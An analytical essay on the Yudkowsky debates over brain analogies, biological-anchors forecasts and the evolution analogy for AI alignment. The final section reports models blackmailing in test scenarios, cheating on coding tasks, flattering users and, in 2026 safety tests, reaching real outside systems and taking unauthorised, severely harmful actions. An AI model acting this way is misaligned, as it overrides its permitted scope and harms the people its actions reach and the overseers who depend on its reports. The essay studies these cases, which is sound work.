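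Yudkowsky had another reason for wanting theory first. He told his acquaintance that even if someone could build an AI without understanding it, they would have no grounds to predict a good outcome. The success of neural networks does not count against this second reason.

### The dispute of March 2023

Debate over these questions peaked in the comments on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a post by the AI researcher Quintin Pope responding to a podcast interview. Pope mostly criticised other arguments, including the evolution analogy, but he also cited Yudkowsky's 2008 writing on neural networks.

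Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, went further, calling the "nothing happens" passage "incorrect mockery" and saying that Yudkowsky still reasons the same way about alignment. He cited a conversation in which the writer Scott Alexander asked whether engineers could learn how evolution gave humans morality and build AIs the same way. Yudkowsky answered that nothing anyone did with gradient descent on a huge network would produce something like an evolved human with a childhood.

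In Turner's reconstruction of the reasoning, which uses flight as the example, bird flight depends on many factors, so you can't copy one and expect the rest to follow. A flying machine must therefore be as similar to a bird as birds are to each other. Turner accepted the first step but rejected the second. If one design has a property, it doesn't follow that another must closely resemble it to have that property too.

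Several commenters defended Yudkowsky by saying that he had only attacked a bad reason for expecting neural networks to work, and that large networks do not work for that reason. They work because training tunes them to predict large amounts of data closely related to human intelligence, and because researchers found architectures that could learn from it. Widening a 2008 network would not have been enough. One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might have privately expected networks to succeed and kept quiet because he thought they were dangerous. This is a weak defence because it could excuse any failed forecast.

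Other commenters pointed to *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, where Yudkowsky does say that theory has to come first. One cited the Montgolfier brothers, who built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke, rather than heat, made it rise. Their theory was wrong, but they could watch what happened and try again. The example fairly answers the comparison with lift, and it fits deep learning well, since researchers there also kept whatever raised test scores.

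Turner later edited his comment to mark where he was interpreting Yudkowsky. He had the stronger argument about the logic, because Yudkowsky did make the claim Turner objected to, in the exception for near-copies of the brain. Yudkowsky's defenders have a reading that fits most of the June post but not that sentence. It is harder to tell whether Yudkowsky is making the same mistake about alignment. His error in 2008 is a reason to check his later arguments for the same gap. Turner identified one possible example, which is that Yudkowsky had not shown which details of human evolution a machine would need to learn human-like values.

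### What the pioneers took from the brain

Many of the people who made neural networks work took likeness to the brain seriously, which suggests that it was not worthless as a guide. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, spent decades on networks because he believed that the way to make machines intelligent was to compute as the brain does. In convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, each unit responds to a small patch of the picture, an arrangement that goes back to studies of the cat visual system.

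Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI, used a more exact comparison in talks from 2014 onwards. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. A person can recognise a face in a tenth of a second, so the brain must do it in about ten sequential steps. If an artificial neuron can do roughly what a biological one does, a large network with about ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

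This is still an argument from the brain, but it relies on more than the "spiderwebby look" that Yudkowsky mocked. Sutskever identified the feature that mattered, the number of steps in sequence, and said why it should carry over. The weak point is the premise that artificial and biological neurons are alike enough. The argument also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right connection strengths, so he and his colleagues had to build the networks to find out.

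On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Sutskever also argued for neural networks without appealing to the brain. He described a network as a computer that you program through training, by showing it inputs, watching what it does and correcting it. A larger network is a more powerful computer, and the question is then what it should learn. The insight behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was that learning to predict the next word would teach it many other tasks.

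Hinton came to think the likeness had limits. He told *MIT Technology Review* in May 2023 that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models have at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. These researchers drew hypotheses from the brain, much as the Wright brothers did from birds, and the likeness kept them working on networks through years of poor results.

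### Counting the brain's operations

Some forecasters use the brain only to estimate how much computing power intelligence needs. In *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who counts the signals passing between neurons each second, arrives at 10^17 operations per second, and proposes to buy a computer that fast. (A hundred trillion connections carrying a thousand signals a second each would give that figure.) In Yudkowsky's example, this person can't explain to someone who has never seen a brain why intelligence needs exactly that many operations, or why computing power should have anything to do with intelligence at all.

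Ajeya Cotra gave a much more careful version in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report she wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second and guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times that to run. Training takes far more, and she estimated the total in several ways:

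| Anchor | Basis for the training estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what a brain computes while growing up: 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24, before adjustments | 5% |
| Neural network | how much data existing networks need as they grow, extended to one of brain-like size; three versions | 65% |
| Genome | a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
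| Evolution | everything that animal nervous systems computed during our evolution, about 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

Cotra then assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of the output of the largest economy. Her median date was about 2050.

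A rough calculation shows how such assumptions yield a date. Suppose training needs 10^35 operations with 2020 algorithms, a figure near the middle of her range. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23, so the gap is about 38 doublings. Higher spending can provide about 16 of them before it reaches the cap. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms together provide about 0.8 a year, so the other 22 take about 27 years, which gives 2047.

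Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar estimate in 1988 to predict human-level AI for about 2010, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra was repeating the mistake. His main objection was that brains and computers use their resources differently. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI arrives when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought three decades gave researchers ample time to find new methods, which would make estimates based on 2020 methods irrelevant. He declined to name a year but said his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050.

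Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he used the framework to put bounds on the date of transformative AI more than to pinpoint it. He agreed that a new method might bring it sooner, but he concluded from Cotra's work that people would probably be able to afford it this century even without one.

Karnofsky's reply answers the objection about watts. Computing power limits how large a network can be and how long it can train, as Cotra showed with data on existing networks, and wattage has no comparable connection to intelligence. But if the framework only gives a bound, many readers were wrong to use its median as a best guess.

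The median has not held up, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 in 2022. Her assumption about algorithms has fared worst. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings, while Cotra had assumed about 0.4. If that rate had held since 2020, the rough calculation above would give about 2030, even with every number from biology unchanged. Yudkowsky was right that the median was too late, and for a reason he gave at the time.

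The computing actually used to train models also looks low compared with the estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train. That limit is about a hundred times the unadjusted lifetime figure, to which Cotra gave the least weight, and a billionth of 10^35. The comparison is not exact, because her totals assumed 2020 algorithms, and because today's models have not yet transformed the economy in the sense she defined.

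Yudkowsky's subtitle still overstates the case against such forecasts. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, predicted human-level AI for the 2020s when most experts thought neural networks had little future. He relied partly on projections of computing power like Moravec's and partly on neuroscience discoveries that modern systems mostly do not use. One good forecast picked out afterwards doesn't vindicate the method, since Moravec's own date passed without human-level AI. But Legg was right that more computing power would matter a great deal, which Yudkowsky's imaginary proposer could not explain in 2008.

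## Does Yudkowsky's own evolution analogy pass the test?

Yudkowsky's best-known argument about AI is itself an analogy between AI training and natural selection, which favoured the spread of genes but produced people who mostly want other things. The comparison shows that training a mind towards a target doesn't guarantee that it will want the target. But it is weak evidence that AI systems will end up wanting something else, and even weaker evidence that their abilities will jump suddenly.

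### Natural selection and the two uses of the analogy

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when they help organisms to reproduce. It favours inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. A child has a 1/2 chance of carrying a given rare gene of its parent, and a niece has a 1/4 chance of carrying her aunt's. Suppose a gene leads a woman to have one fewer child and help her sister raise three more. On average the gene loses 1/2 of a copy and gains 3/4, so it spreads.

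Hardly anyone tries to maximise this quantity. Our ancestors did better if they liked sugar and fat, which were scarce, and people now eat ice cream. They also did better if they liked sex, and people now use contraception. The desires once led to more descendants and survived after conditions changed. Yudkowsky expects something similar from AI training:

| | Evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
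| Process | natural selection | gradient descent |
| What it favours | inclusive genetic fitness | low error, or high reward |
| What it adjusts | genes | connection strengths |
| Result | a human brain | a trained network |
| Later change | modern life | use outside training, with greater abilities |

In "A List of Lethalities" (2022), also published as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes, "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness". He concludes that training on even a very exact and simple target does not produce a mind that aims at it, and adds that this is what happened "in the only case we know about".

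*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, goes further and claims that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. The book's thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

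The analogy's other use is to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden rise in an AI's general ability during which alignment methods stop working. In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky says humans did not abandon genetic fitness when they took up farming, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. He says the break came later, during a quick burst of technology that included contraception, when many of the conditions that had tied human desires to fitness failed together.

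He also offers a causal explanation. Training corrects a mind's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a mind with the wrong goal can behave well in every situation that training covers, so nothing corrects the goal. He sums this up as "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far".

### Will AI abilities jump as human abilities did?

Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. On his account, what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, because only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans got around this with culture, which passes on some of what each generation learned.

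He estimates how much difference that made:

- Twenty years is about 630 million seconds. A brain that makes two updates a second therefore makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one.
- If one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances by the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation. Pope rounds this to 100,000 times the speed of genetic evolution.

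The estimate assumes that half a second of learning in one brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection across a species. Pope thinks it is worth more, but he measures neither. The figure of one part in 10,000 is also a guess, and if it were one part in a billion, culture would be barely faster than genes.

Most importantly, the estimate explains a *jump* only if earlier animals passed on next to nothing. If apes already passed on one part in 100,000, learning would have outpaced their genes about 12,000-fold before humans appeared, and human culture would have been only a tenfold improvement.

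If Pope is right about the cause, AI developers can't expect a comparable gain. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small change to the design. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the old work would add comparatively little. Pope compares evolution to a car-maker whose cars explode because "insane space clowns" fitted landmines as hubcaps, a case from which other car-makers have nothing to learn.

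Pope's argument applies Yudkowsky's 2008 standard to Yudkowsky's own analogy. Pope asks what mechanism caused the abrupt jump in human capabilities, and concludes that if that mechanism is absent from AI development, forecasters should not mention evolution at all. He still thinks AI systems might advance very fast, either by speeding up AI research or by gathering new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance.

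The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Pope's conclusion went too far. He argued that if human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so the opposite history must be at least a little worrying. The logic is sound, but it shows only that the history is some evidence for worry. Pope's objection is about the strength of that evidence, which could still be close to zero.

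Mowshowitz's other reply is stronger. He pointed out that Pope's two routes to fast progress look a lot like culture, since AIs that improve AI research resemble humans working out how to teach other humans. An AI that could do the work of a human researcher, at machine speed and in many copies, might speed up progress enormously. But this argument depends on what such an AI could do, and would be just as good if nobody knew how humans evolved.

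Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputed Pope's history in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals already pass on what they have learned or built. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. Some monkey neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which would suit a brain for learning by imitation. They make up about 10% of the neurons in the brain areas where researchers found them. Kulveit found it odd that animals with these abilities would have left such a large benefit from culture unused.

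Kulveit proposes instead that culture began a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread and compete much faster than genes do. This process might have needed a particular discovery to start, rather than a larger capacity to pass things on. He imagines a spell of exactly 128 bits that gives its user a large advantage. Apes might be able to transmit 128 bits for ages and gain nothing from it until one of them discovered the spell.

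A commenter replied that without symbolic language, none of the animal channels can carry general knowledge of the world. Another doubted that the jump came with our species. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago with only a moderate advantage over other hominids, and the dramatic change came with farming, about 12,000 years ago.

If informed people can't agree on when human ability jumped, they can hardly claim to know why. This undermines both Pope's claim that the mechanism is known and absent from AI, and Yudkowsky's analogy, which needs a known connection that also holds for AI. Kulveit was sceptical of drawing strong conclusions about sudden jumps from human evolution.

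Better arguments about sudden jumps start from AI systems themselves. In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that a jump could happen when language models learn to improve without new human data, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did when it became superhuman within days. Pope answered that this works only where a system can judge its own outputs better than it can produce them, as in games and mathematics. Researchers can use actual models to test who is right.

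### Selection acts on genes, gradient descent on the whole network

People rarely dispute the premise, in the analogy about goals, that humans don't aim at genetic fitness, but one of Kulveit's commenters disputed its importance. The commenter argued that humans look very successful by evolution's measure, even with contraception, because there are about 8 billion of them and at most 300,000 chimpanzees. Others answered that birth rates in industrialised countries are now too low to replace the population. The size of the human population shows that human desires have served fitness so far, but Yudkowsky worries about minds that serve a target for a long time without wanting it.

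Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a stronger objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every connection strength in a network. They compare selection to tuning a program that trains a network. It is no surprise if that network picks up unexpected habits, but this is weak evidence about a network that developers train themselves.

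The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters and so holds two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes. Hinton puts the brain's connections at about 100 trillion, or roughly 17,000 for every bit in the genome. So genes can bias how a brain grows, but they can't specify in any detail what it will believe or want.

Barnett and his co-authors think human learning is the closer comparison, since it also changes the connections that produce behaviour. If everyone in a culture regards lending money at interest as immoral, a child raised in it will very probably agree. They conclude that "you do get what you train for". The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and would lose business under the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. That is a reason to check how they chose their example, though it doesn't make their point about the genome wrong.

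The example is a favourable one, since many children learn to follow their parents' rules only while somebody is watching. The comparison with human learning matches AI training better in what gets adjusted, but a child starts with a brain that evolved among other humans, and nobody knows how much of moral learning depends on that.

Pope added that ancestral and modern humans are the results of separate training runs in different environments, not one trained system in two settings. Each person's brain learns from scratch, and people who love ice cream have tasted it. On this view, we can learn little from the human case about how a finished model will behave somewhere new. Mowshowitz replied that this is hardly comforting, because it makes a mind's values depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing.

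Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, argues that the difference makes AI more dangerous. Our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly. A small genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendliness, so the simplest solution was to build people who really were friendly, at least some of the time. A large network has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly words without caring about anyone. The supplement compares this to predicting what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

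This is the kind of causal argument Yudkowsky asked for in 2008. It depends on how strongly gradient descent favours simple solutions, and the supplement concedes that it favours them somewhat. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an AI optimist and an AI pessimist, the optimist argues that networks can handle new cases only because of this bias. If the optimist is right, a network trained on billions of examples of helpful behaviour might well learn to be helpful, though the simplest pattern in the examples could be one that nobody intended.

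Whichever side is right about simplicity, the supplement's argument makes evolution a poor guide to what AI systems will want, because if genuine friendliness arose from the genome's small size, humans are evidence only about minds built from small genomes. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in 2022, when he dismissed the "information bottleneck" as a rationalisation by people who ignore the one real case of an optimisation process that produced general intelligence. But he had argued in 2008 that a difference in internal structure can outweigh any number of similarities, and that principle still applies when the similarity favours his conclusion.

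### Selective breeding as a rival analogy

In 2022 Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training because developers can shape training deliberately. He suggested animal breeding instead. He thought humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the whole present range of human behaviour. With careful breeders, the method might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

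A LessWrong writer developed the idea in early 2026. Dog breeders choose which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as AI developers choose training data and rewards. Dogs turned out rather well, judged by what their breeders selected for. They have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and respond more strongly to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

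Breeding can also go wrong. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions experimenters who selected insects for small populations, expecting them to breed less. The insects ate one another's larvae instead. Farmers who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got hens that bullied their neighbours into laying fewer. The optimist replies that these breeders failed to think about what they were rewarding, and that AI developers can supervise much more closely. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English, but AI developers can specify the right output for billions of inputs.

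A member of MIRI's staff answered the breeding comparison by pointing to tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't tell orange from green. Selection doesn't constrain traits that nobody checks. He added that bulldogs ended up with breathing problems even though breeders start from a familiar animal, and that AI developers start from something much stranger. The LessWrong writer conceded that even a superintelligent dog might not be safe, since it could decide to replace its owners with better ones.

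Breeding is still a better analogy than natural selection for the question of goals, because a breeder has a purpose and can correct mistakes. Its record is mixed, since breeders often get most of what they select for, along with side effects they didn't foresee. But Yudkowsky is worried about AI that is smarter than its makers, and no breeder has produced an animal smarter than the breeder.

### The argument without evolution

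In 2025, MIRI's Rob Bensinger gave the fullest defence of the analogy when he replied to the philosopher William MacAskill's review of the book. MacAskill had said the analogy was fine for giving a layperson the gist, including the point that you don't automatically get what you trained for, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is.

Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky and Soares use the human case to illustrate a mechanism, not to argue that developers will fail to align AI because evolution failed to align humans. He said that, by default, the link between a training target and what a much smarter mind ends up pursuing is complicated and depends on accidents. He noted that the book discusses the differences between evolution and AI training, and rests much of its case on other chapters. Researchers happened to notice the problem first through evolution, he said, but anyone can see it from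 first principles.

He then restated the argument without evolution:

1. Training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives, which balance out to give success in training.
2. Today's AI systems show many signs of such drives, which conflict with one another and are often strange, even when companies try hard to make the systems behave normally.
3. Developers' fixes tend to hide these problems without removing the causes. A restraint may work until a user switches to Portuguese.

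Bensinger expects such patches to fail as AI systems become more capable, because they will find options that nobody anticipated in training. He compares this to a general who receives one new soldier a day. Tests on the general while he can't stage a coup do not show what he will do when he can, however slowly his army grows.

The restated argument stands without the evolution analogy and is better for omitting it. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about existing AI systems, so researchers can check them, which partly answers the charge by Barnett and colleagues that the book's theory is unfalsifiable. Step 1 is a generalisation, but experiments on networks can support or weaken it too. The three steps establish that developers have poor control over the drives of AI systems, but not that the result is "vanishingly unlikely" to be acceptable. That conclusion also requires showing that the leftover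 drives will dominate once a system is powerful, and that developers won't find and correct them before then.

Bensinger's account also fits the 2025 defence better than it fits the 2022 essay. In the essay, Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence when he called it "our one data point" and told readers to be suspicious of anyone who ignored it.

### What trained models have done

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement lists misbehaviour by AI models up to 2025, including blackmail in test scenarios, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. They attribute it to "alien drives". Barnett and his co-authors reply that all of it is recognisably human, and rare. Both descriptions fit the list, so it is little help in choosing between them.

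They also disagree about what good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendliness because companies trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and his co-authors say the same reasoning would let you suspect that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. But nobody selected the colleague for seeming generous in exactly that situation. A model's behaviour in circumstances its developers didn't plan for is more informative.

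Several such cases became public in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached real outside systems during safety tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described unauthorised actions by one of its models in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases from the company's own tests. The instructions had falsely told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the assigned task. In a simulated replay, the worst-behaved model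 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has given the evaluator METR access for an independent investigation.

These findings support Yudkowsky's modest claim that training for good behaviour doesn't reliably produce it. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, and it could not find a single cause in the training, which fits Bensinger's point about how little developers understand. But the models pursued their assigned task far too hard, unlike humans who have lost interest in spreading their genes. Further training also seems to have helped, as the critics would expect, although Anthropic warns that results from a simulation may not carry over to the real world. The incidents favour neither side on whether a superintelligence's goals would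 almost certainly be fatal to humans, because they involved models that people could still stop, study and retrain.
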